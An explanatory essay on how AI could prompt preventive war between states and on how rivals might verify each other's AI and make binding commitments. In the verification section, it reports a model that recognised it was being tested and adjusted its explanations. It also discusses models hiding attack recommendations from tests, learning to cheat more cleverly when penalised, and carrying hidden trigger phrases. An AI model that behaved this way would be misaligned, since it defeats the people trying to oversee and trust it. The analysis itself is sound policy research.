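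The speed of the shift matters more than its size. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5 after the first period, A could count on 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 later. Together with the 100 from the first period, that would match what A expects from war, so a larger drop in a single period leads to war. But if the whole fall from 0.6 to 0.3 came in four equal steps, B could give A 90 in the first period, followed by 75, 60, 45 and 20. These payments add up to 290, and in every period A does as well by taking them as by attacking. B never has to keep a promise against its own interest, because each payment is just enough to prevent an attack in that period.

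B gets 210 this way and 185 from war, so a loyal advisor to B might well recommend slowing down. It might also recommend pretending to slow down. If A accepted the first payment and B then revealed that A's chance had already fallen to 0.3, A would have to settle for 110 instead of 200.

### When a good forecast starts the war

More accurate advice does not remove this cause of war. Suppose A sees only a 25 per cent probability that its chance of winning will fall to 0.3, and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.6. If it stays there, A can count on 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 after the first period, compared with 110 if it falls. Waiting is then worth up to 100 + 0.75 × 230 + 0.25 × 110 = 300, which is more than the 290 A expects from striking now, so A keeps the peace.

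Suppose A now gets an advisor that can tell for certain how B's research will turn out. Three times in four, the advisor reports that nothing will change, and A stays at peace, as it would have done without the forecast. One time in four, A learns that it is about to fall behind and attacks, so the forecast raises the risk of war from zero to 25 per cent.

Better forecasting can also prevent wars. If A had thought it had an even chance of falling behind, waiting would have been worth only 270, and A would have attacked without further advice. A perfect forecast would then prevent half of those wars. In this example, better forecasting causes wars when A initially puts its chance of falling behind below one-third and prevents them when A puts it higher.

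### A lead that cancels earlier promises

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no coalition of others could resist the side that holds it. Patell and Guest mention several ways AI might provide one, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and very skilful influence operations. In the example, if A's rival gained such an advantage, A's later chance of winning would fall to zero, and peace would be worth at most 100 to A. A would then prefer to fight now even with a one-in-four chance of victory, because fighting would be worth 0.25 × 500 − 10 = 115.

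Such a lead would also remove most of a government's reasons for keeping its word. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that states mostly keep commitments because they will deal with each other again and can expect sanctions or retaliation if they don't. Nobody could punish a state with a decisive advantage, so every treaty it had signed earlier would depend on its goodwill. A might be content for B to have superintelligent AI if B could guarantee to leave A alone and share some of the new wealth. Without that guarantee, A has to decide whether to strike before B gains the lead. B having an aligned advisor would not reassure A, because the advisor would help B break its promise if B wanted to.

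The side in front may also have a motive to strike. The same essay warns that if new technology made attack much easier than defence, a leader might attack a follower to stop it from developing dangerous weapons of its own.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this fear into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to win dominance through superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, bombing. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop the project before it succeeds.

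A government that is unwilling to start a preventive war might still try sabotage, even if it would probably fail. Suppose A is in this position and would lose 6 by attempting sabotage, mostly through B's retaliation. If the sabotage works, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and peace is worth up to 100 + 230 = 330 to A over the five periods. If it fails and A's chance falls to 0.3, peace is worth at most 210. Sabotage is then worth trying if it is more than 5 per cent likely to succeed. This threshold is lower when A has more to lose from B's project. If failure would leave B with a decisive advantage and A with only 100, a 3 per cent chance is enough.

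Critics doubt that the threat to strike is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

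Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, their security is lax, and their chip supply chains are fragile. They suggest setting the threshold at the point where AI systems carry out all AI research themselves, a process they call an intelligence recursion. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks this process could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if they had ways to check each other's progress.

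Another objection is that the threat gives a determined racer little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if a rival raced anyway, because the rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than saying MAIM would prevent the race. But in the example, slowing B down is enough to avoid war, because the same shift in power leads to war if it comes in one jump but not if it comes in four steps.

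*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but each state also has reason to protect its research from thieves and terrorists. Hendrycks and Khoja also admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. In their view, these dangers come from the race itself, and MAIM would make them easier to manage. That is plausible if states respond in small, well-understood steps, but much less plausible if one side attacks in a hurry on doubtful intelligence.

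### Promising not to use the lead

Patell and Guest explore the opposite approach, in which the leader reassures the side that is falling behind. Their strategy, which they call restraint, is for the United States to show that it would not threaten another state's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other strategies, but they do not claim it is the best one.

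Earlier in the running example, B could reveal its resolve by paying for a deployment that a bluffer would not pay for. It is harder for the side that is ahead to prove peaceful intentions this way, because a deceiver has more to gain. Suppose an aggressive B would gain 200 by overrunning A once it was far ahead, while a peaceful B only wants to avoid a war now. The aggressive B will match whatever the peaceful B is willing to spend on reassurance, because it wants both to avoid a war now and to conquer A later. A therefore learns nothing about B's intentions from money that B spends in advance, or in regular instalments whatever happens.

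A penalty for breaking the promise could work, but only if B would lose more than 200 from it. Public promises are unlikely to carry such a penalty. Voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an enemy when doing so benefits their own country, and other governments may no longer be able to punish anyone. Patell and Guest add that a state's aims can change with its leaders, or with the temptation of so much power, so even perfect knowledge of B's present intentions would not guarantee that B would keep its promise.

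Their options fare differently if the leader does gain a decisive advantage:

| Option | How it would restrain the leader | With a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, public vows and stronger legislative control over war | Breaking the promise costs reputation and support | Probably too weak alone |
| Assets held by a third party (escrow) | The leader loses them if it attacks | Could work if they are worth more than conquest and the leader can't seize them |
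| AI systems that can't or won't help with conquest | The leader lacks the means to attack | Could work if rivals can confirm it and later systems keep the limit |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack ("active shields") | The leader can't use them to strike first | Could work if they make up enough of the arsenal and nobody can deceive them |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after a first strike | Punishment follows without anyone's decision | Could work if the loss is large enough and the leader can't build replacements |

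The United States could adopt the milder options now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, including a covert one. Patell and Guest note that a recent proposal for war powers reform covers combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. The proposal might therefore not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

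The stronger options, such as escrow, are difficult to carry out. If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, B can wait for them and then attack. To avoid this, B could keep AI chips indefinitely in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if B attacked. A sum that seems enormous today may also be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest pledging things that would stay scarce, such as prized historical artefacts. B might still take the assets back by force, though it would then have to attack A and the third party at the same time.

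The limits on AI systems and weapons would have to be broad. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, and might help build a successor without the limit. A simple rule, such as requiring missiles to disable themselves inside a rival's territory, would be easier to agree on than one that requires a machine to judge who started a war.

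Patell and Guest acknowledge that the strongest measures would require the United States to give up some sovereignty, which they think it is very unlikely to accept today and perhaps should not accept. They also warn that new controls on AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons were close, and so provoke the attack the controls were meant to prevent. Strict limits on AI could block useful research. A method for permanently fixing an AI's rules could make bad rules permanent, and if others know a state can bind itself, they might press it to commit to unreasonable demands.

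The outlook is more hopeful when the rival, A, is unsure of the danger. A may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it for conquest. Suppose A thinks each of these is 60 per cent likely, given the ones before it. Its chance of being overrun is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If A expects to keep its 0.6 chance of winning as long as it isn't overrun, waiting is worth at most 280, so it attacks. If diplomacy and legal limits lowered only the likelihood of conquest by a leader with a decisive advantage, to 40 per cent, A's chance of being overrun would fall to about 14 per cent, and waiting would be worth up to 297. Such measures can therefore prevent a war even if they would never satisfy a rival certain of disaster. They may need to last only until A catches up.

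### How strong is the case for striking?

Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues near the low end. The likelihood depends largely on whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

In his essay in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that the leader could disarm or block a nuclear rival, mainly because doing either would be so complex. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work on the first attempt, without any realistic test. Meanwhile, the rival could add decoys, move its submarines or hide small nuclear devices in the leader's territory. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed A has little reason to panic, and a good advisor could prevent a war by telling it so.

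Nuclear weapons also make striking first much more dangerous. In the example, A should wait if war would cost it more than 200, even if waiting meant losing all the later income. But a government that expected to lose its country as well as the income might accept far greater losses from war. Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He recommends that the leading side avoid exaggerating what its AI will do, but observes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

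A may also doubt that an attack would stop B. Mueller thinks American AI companies would be hard to cripple because they are numerous and spread out. He adds that China might prefer to let the United States make the discoveries and then copy them, in which case attacking American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to steal. A country that has prepared to survive falling behind also has less reason to start a war over it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race.

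Power might also shift slowly enough for the two governments to renegotiate in time. Vaynman and Volpe, two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at nearly the same time, and any lead to be of uncertain size and duration. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly argue against MAIM that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The present gap alone can't settle this disagreement, because in the model A's reason to strike depends on how far its chance of winning falls before the two governments can agree on new terms. If research speeds up enough, months may be too little time to reach that agreement.

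Whether abundance would make conquest pointless depends on who controls the new wealth. If AI made the disputed income ten times larger after the first period, peace would be worth at most 1,290 to A and an immediate war 2,450, so A would have a much stronger reason to fight. If AI instead made each side rich at home, A would prefer to wait if a war would destroy more than 80 of its own new wealth. But that holds only if A expects to keep this wealth after B pulls ahead.

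Abundance might also reduce B's desire to take it. Patell and Guest suggest that a leader who could outgrow its rivals might see little gain in ruling them as a tyrant, though they doubt this would be enough to make its promises believable. For the side falling behind, *AI takeoff and nuclear war* recommends early agreements to share both the benefits of AI and power over it, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake and might not accept wealth as a substitute.

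## Can each side inspect the other's AI?

In the five-period example, B can avoid a war by gaining strength in four steps instead of one, but only if A can tell that B is slowing down. Other ways of keeping the peace also depend on inspection. An advisor that never lies helps B only if A can confirm that it never lies, and a mediator works only if both sides are sure which programme it is running.

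A has to find out five things about B's AI, each harder than the one before: how much computing power B has, what B uses it for, which model is running on it, what B's officials have told that model to do, and what the model would do in a crisis. Inspectors can count computers by walking through a building, but knowing what a model would do in a crisis requires predicting its response to events that have never happened.

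### Counting the chips

Companies train leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting secret training or secret data centres by how much help they need from the suspected country. Some, such as satellite images, need little or none. Others, such as site visits, need the country's permission. The rest need special rules for advanced chips.

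The supply chain for AI chips also makes inspection easier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Inspectors could start from these companies' sales records and check that every chip sold to B is somewhere B has declared.

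Inspectors can miss a cluster the size of a university laboratory's without much risk, but they need to find one the size of a warehouse. MIRI's draft bans any training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and puts every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under supervision. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach the banned level. A thousand hidden chips, which would cost roughly $30 million at the 2025 prices MIRI gives, would need about a month.

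A chip count shows only how much B could train at the sites A knows about. B could train more than the count suggests by smuggling chips, building secret sites or training more efficiently. Even so, governments have more experience with this kind of inspection than with any of the others, because they have counted missiles and monitored reactors for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips need not be harder than the problems inspectors managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could quickly extend.

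### Checking what the chips are used for

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for paying customers. To tell which they are doing, inspectors need records of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to collect them. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between chips. The data centre keeps the copy and gives A only a fingerprint of it, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the copy. A then picks a few moments at random. B loads the copied data from each one onto an isolated computer, which confirms the fingerprint and checks whether the declared work would have produced that data.

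Random checks catch large deceptions much more easily than small ones. If B falsified 1 per cent of its records, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If B falsified 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. A secret months-long training run would probably leave enough false records for A to notice, but a few minutes of forbidden advice during a crisis might not.

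B could also defeat the system by routing data around the taps or by using chips without them. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so inspectors have to accept small mismatches, and B could try to hide cheating within that margin. The overview's design is for the near future, and parts of it are still tentative.

### Proving which model is running

Even if A has tested one of B's models and is satisfied with it, B still has to show that it is using that model and not another one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims governments might want to check, along with whether a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them.

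In principle, B can use cryptography to prove to A which model produced an answer. B first gives A a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. With each answer, B's computer also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets A verify that weights with that fingerprint produced the answer, without revealing the weights. These proofs take a great deal of computation for large models, and the low-trust overview treats them as a fallback, to use "if and when they mature".

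In a cheaper method, the chip uses a secret key inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends this kind of hardware check, together with audit trails that are hard to falsify and legal protection for whistleblowers, because companies' self-reports are not enough. Someone who extracted the key or built a flaw into the chip at the factory could forge the signature.

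Neither method proves that B's leaders listen to the approved model. They could run it in the monitored building and take advice from a different model elsewhere. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a second advisor could fit in a room that satellite images would not reveal.

### Reading its instructions

An advisor's behavior depends heavily on the text its principal gives it. If the taps captured that text, inspectors could check whether B had told its model to prepare a first strike. Such checks would strengthen the case for Patell and Guest's suggestion that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern its AI systems.

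But B's instructions are among the most damaging things it could show A. In the first example, A would learn from B's orders to its negotiator that B can concede as much as 75, and would then demand 75. B can also keep an order out of the written instructions by training the model to pursue a goal without being told to, or to treat a harmless-looking phrase as a command.

### Why access to the weights does not settle behaviour

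If B handed over its model's weights, A would have everything that distinguishes that model from others of the same design, but A still wouldn't know what the model would do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why in the full version of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights set by an automatic process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with certain inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

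If A had the model's weights, it could ask the model any question, but it wouldn't know which questions would expose a danger. There are too many possible crises to test them all, and the model's response to each would also depend on its instructions, its tools and messages from other systems.

The two sides could run tests together without handing over the weights. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can compute on private material without exposing it. B could bring its model and A its crisis scenarios, and neither would see the other's material. According to the report, such a centre and its monitoring hardware still have to be built. Even then, the tests would show only how the model responds to those scenarios under the instructions it was given.

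Tests would be weaker evidence if the model could detect them. Suppose B's model would recommend an attack in 5 per cent of real crises. In 1,000 realistic tests, it should do so about 50 times. If it detected 90 per cent of the tests and never recommended an attack in those, A would see only about five such recommendations and estimate the rate at 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true figure.

Current models already show signs of this. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. On an internal safety benchmark for computer use, 3.4 per cent of Astra's results were misaligned, compared with 18.8 per cent for an earlier model. But when OpenAI tested how well Astra could evade oversight, the model recognised that it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study,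 so the lower rate is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

For years, developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although the model still struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Strategic advice is a complex task, so written reasoning may remain useful to inspectors for a while. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until this year, says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He was describing companies that want honest models, whereas B might want its model to look peaceful to A's inspectors whether or not it was.

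Inspectors could instead use interpretability methods to examine the model's internal states while it works. This could reveal a plan that the model never writes down, but interpretability is the least mature of these approaches. A model may represent a plan in a form that researchers have not learned to recognise, and B could keep training its model until it no longer triggered A's detectors.

OpenAI is now letting outsiders try several of these methods on its models. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four groups of assessors, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for evidence of whether training rewarded models for undermining oversight, whether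 models have tried to do so, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Inspectors from a rival government would probably get even less access.

Even a perfect inspection of an aligned advisor would leave A guessing what B will want in a few years' time.

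### When an inspection reveals too much

The agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI ask for confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, to be left out of the published report. States also worry about exposing secrets, and they have more at stake. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. Their answer, as summarised in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state's security.

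Suppose a treaty limiting AI is worth 20 to B. If B cheats without being caught, it gains another 30. If A catches it, the treaty collapses and B loses the 20. Let t be the chance that an inspection catches a cheat. B does better on average by cheating if 30 × (1 − t) is more than 20 × t, so t has to be at least 0.6 to deter it. But more thorough inspections also teach A more about B's defences, which lowers B's payoff by 40 × t whether it cheats or not. B will therefore reject any inspection with t above 0.5. No value of t is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough for B to accept, so there is no treaty, even though B would be better off with one that was honoured.

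If a better method halved the leak, B would lose only 12 from an inspection with t = 0.6 and be left with 8. B would then let the inspectors in, even though they would be no better at catching cheats. In the earlier example of an army with a hidden weak point, a strong B also kept inspectors out because of what an inspection would leak.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. Katzke and Futerman draw on a 2023 paper by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which identifies two features that make it worse. If inspectors can't easily tell military uses from civilian ones, they have to look more closely. If the technology is spread throughout the armed forces and the economy, a close look reveals more. Katzke and Futerman conclude that controls on AI in general would probably fail, because AI has both features. They are more hopeful about controls on building superintelligence, which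 in their view would need exceptionally large data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. States could protect many of their secrets by keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI.

This distinction may be hard to maintain. Patell and Guest point out that the Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also train leading models for ordinary customers. The distinction also offers little help with inspecting an advisor that is already in use. An advisor on war and diplomacy needs access to its government's secrets, which makes it dangerous to let a rival inspect it.

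Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections need not be very reliable, because a race to superintelligence is what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In their illustration, the payoffs to A are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A should hold back whenever q is above one-ninth, so inspections would be good enough even if they left A only 20 per cent sure that B would hold back.

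This result depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2 to A. If it were worth 9, A would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that B would hold back before doing the same. If it were worth more than 10, A would race however sure it was, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons to think a lone racer would gain little: its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the superintelligence, and whoever controlled the system could overthrow democracy at home. A government confident that its AI would be aligned could dismiss the danger of losing control. It would then expect more from winning the race, so both sides would need more reliable inspections to trust each other.

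### An inspector that forgets

Human inspectors remember what they see. An AI inspector, like the sealed computer described earlier, could examine B's records in isolation, answer an agreed question with only yes or no, and then erase its memory. In the example above, this might reduce the harm from the leak to almost nothing, so B could accept an inspection thorough enough to deter cheating.

Some of the technology for these inspections exists. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to another party, who sees nothing else. Amodo mentions proofs of secure erasure, which show that a machine's memory has been wiped. In one version, the examiner fills the memory with random numbers and asks for them back. If the machine returns them all, its memory had no room for anything else. This can't rule out that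 a copy left the machine earlier, so the room that houses it would also have to block every signal.

One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but twenty can pick out one item from a million, so the two sides would have to agree on a short list of questions in advance. B could also give the inspector false records, just as it could give them to an honest advisor, and the inspector would then erase the evidence.

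Deciding who should build the inspector is harder. B will fear that an inspector built by A would leak its secrets, while A will fear that one built by B would always approve B's AI. They could write the program together and publish it, but they would also need a machine to run it on, and one side may distrust the other's chips. To address this, B could build ten identical machines and let A choose nine to take apart. If one machine were rigged, there would be only a one-in-ten chance that it was the one left to use.

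A forgetful inspector works when it is simple enough for experts to understand completely. A short program can compare a list of chips with a limit or check a fingerprint. But to judge whether B's advisor would recommend a surprise attack, the inspector would have to be a very capable AI, and nobody could establish its behaviour from its weights either. Each side could bring its own inspector and accept a yes only when both agreed, but B would have to trust that A's inspector wasn't answering no to gain an advantage. A forgetful inspector therefore eases the trade-off more for questions about chips and training than for questions about intentions.

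### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, relies on the measures that are easiest to check. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries could join later. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission and monitoring. The developer would have to submit a report with its code, data and expected use of computing power, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. A joint technical body could stop a run midway. It would also monitor the factories that make AI chips and close any monitored data centre whose operator couldn't show what its chips were doing.

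Either government could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and both would keep using their own intelligence services. Whistleblowers could report violations confidentially. But according to MIRI's summary of the draft, a council must unanimously approve short-notice inspections, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Unless the full text provides otherwise, the suspected country could block the inspection, although its refusal would itself be a warning sign. The draft allows penalties up to targeted military action for confirmed breaches.

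The limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times their proposed limit. They want a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computing power. For that reason the draft also restricts some research, which is much harder to monitor than chips, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informers.

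*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that counting computation is a substitute for checking whether an AI is safe, and explains that researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to build inspections around it. Under MIRI's draft, two rivals could keep their existing advisors, and neither would learn what the other's advisor had been told to do. The draft could still make war less likely by slowing the shifts in power that lead to preventive attacks.

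Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. They propose some protections, such as letting inspectors read training data only at the secure site. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Where official talks stand

The current AI dialogue between the US and China came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and neither government has announced any inspections. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted before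 that round in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

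Each side would find it hard to inspect the other's AI. To confirm that a person makes the decision, A would have to see inside B's military command system, and B could change the arrangement with a software update an hour after the inspectors left. The Oxford Martin School's report predicts that detailed rules for AI in weapons will face severe political obstacles, for much the same reasons. Neither side can therefore readily check whether the other is keeping to the presidents' one reported agreement on military AI.

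Counting China's chips may be getting harder. Bessent said that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply, although he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, sales records from Nvidia and TSMC will no longer show how many chips it has. American export controls give China a stronger reason to try, and the Commerce Department tightened them again in the week of the summit.

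Testing is a more modest subject for cooperation. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). Shared methods would help each government understand the other's safety claims, but they could also help a developer train a model to pass the tests. Researchers from both countries are also working on inspection methods. Five days after the summit, Shih, Song and colleagues (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026) described how the two governments could turn broad aims into claims each could check, through outside oversight, technical proof or monitoring of the underlying infrastructure. They caution that these methods are at different stages of development and that finding arrangements both governments would accept will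 take more research and testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

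## Could AI make promises between rivals binding, and would that bring peace?

In the five-period example, A attacks because B can't make a binding promise to keep paying once it is stronger. If B could, it might commit to giving A 60 in each period, or 300 in all. A would accept, because it expects only 290 from war, and B would keep 200, which is more than the 185 it expects from war. The binding promise removes the reason for the war, even though B still becomes much stronger than A.

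B is tempted to break its promise after the first period, when it still owes A 240 of the remaining 400. If B offered only the 110 that A could now expect from fighting, it would gain 130. The promise is therefore binding only if B cannot break it or would lose more than 130 by doing so. Governments have few ways to bind themselves like this, and AI might add some.

### Devices that bind one side

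A government can bind itself by building a machine that acts without human approval when stated conditions are met. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways AI systems might make believable commitments, the Soviet Union presumably built nuclear controls that sensors alone could trigger. Rivals can easily understand simple machines like this if they know about them, but the Soviet Union told outsiders little about its own.

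B could build a device that destroyed 150 worth of its own assets if it missed a payment. But B gains only 15 from the deal compared with war, so it would refuse if it thought the chance of an accidental trigger was above 10 per cent. According to the survey, unusual weather has brought automatic nuclear systems close to a mistaken launch. A simple machine also can't distinguish a payment missed because of a flood from one missed because of a lie.

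An AI could judge such cases better. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, suggests that each side could give AI systems the authority to retaliate in proportion to the breach. The systems would retaliate even when this no longer served their own side, when a rival might expect human leaders to hold back. But A would find it harder to check a system that uses judgement than one that follows a simple rule. A would have to confirm that the system would act against B's orders.

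A government could also appoint an agent whose aims differ from its own. If a company's owners tell a manager to keep the company in the market regardless of profit, a new competitor will expect a longer fight than the owners would have put up. Similarly, a government could hand its side of a treaty to an AI whose only goal is to carry out the treaty. But the rival has to believe that the appointment is real and permanent, and the AI may be no easier to understand than the government.

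A good reputation is a weaker guarantee, because if the stakes keep rising, a state that plans to cheat later has a strong reason to be honest now. One reader of the survey replied that early dealings also let the two sides arrange to settle important matters in many small steps, where honesty remains in each side's interest. B's four-step rise in the earlier example worked this way.

### Programs that read each other

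Two sides can also make their commitments depend on each other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, give a standard set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Here they describe two rivals who meet once, with A's payoff first:

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by attacking, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both attack and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each from peace.

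Suppose that each side hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other side's program, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme. A's program keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise attacks. Both sides get 2 if B submits the same program, but B gets at most 1 if it submits anything else. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the two programs form what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to 1984.

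An arrangement in which programs cooperate only if their code matches is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one side adds a comment to its code, the programs no longer match and they attack each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two rival governments would be very unlikely to write identical programs in the first place.

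*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the test for identical code with a search for a proof. A's program keeps the peace if it can prove that B's program will too. It never keeps the peace with an attacker, and it can cooperate with programs written quite differently. Two such programs keep the peace with each other instead of waiting forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then by the theorem it can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both programs keep the peace". If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and keep the peace, making the statement true. By the theorem, the proof therefore exists. The 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited time to search. A program that never reaches a decision needs a default, and *A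 Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests that the default could be to attack.

This has worked much less well in practice. Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that researchers have achieved proof-based cooperation only between programs written in a special logical language. In a 2013 tournament where ordinary programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

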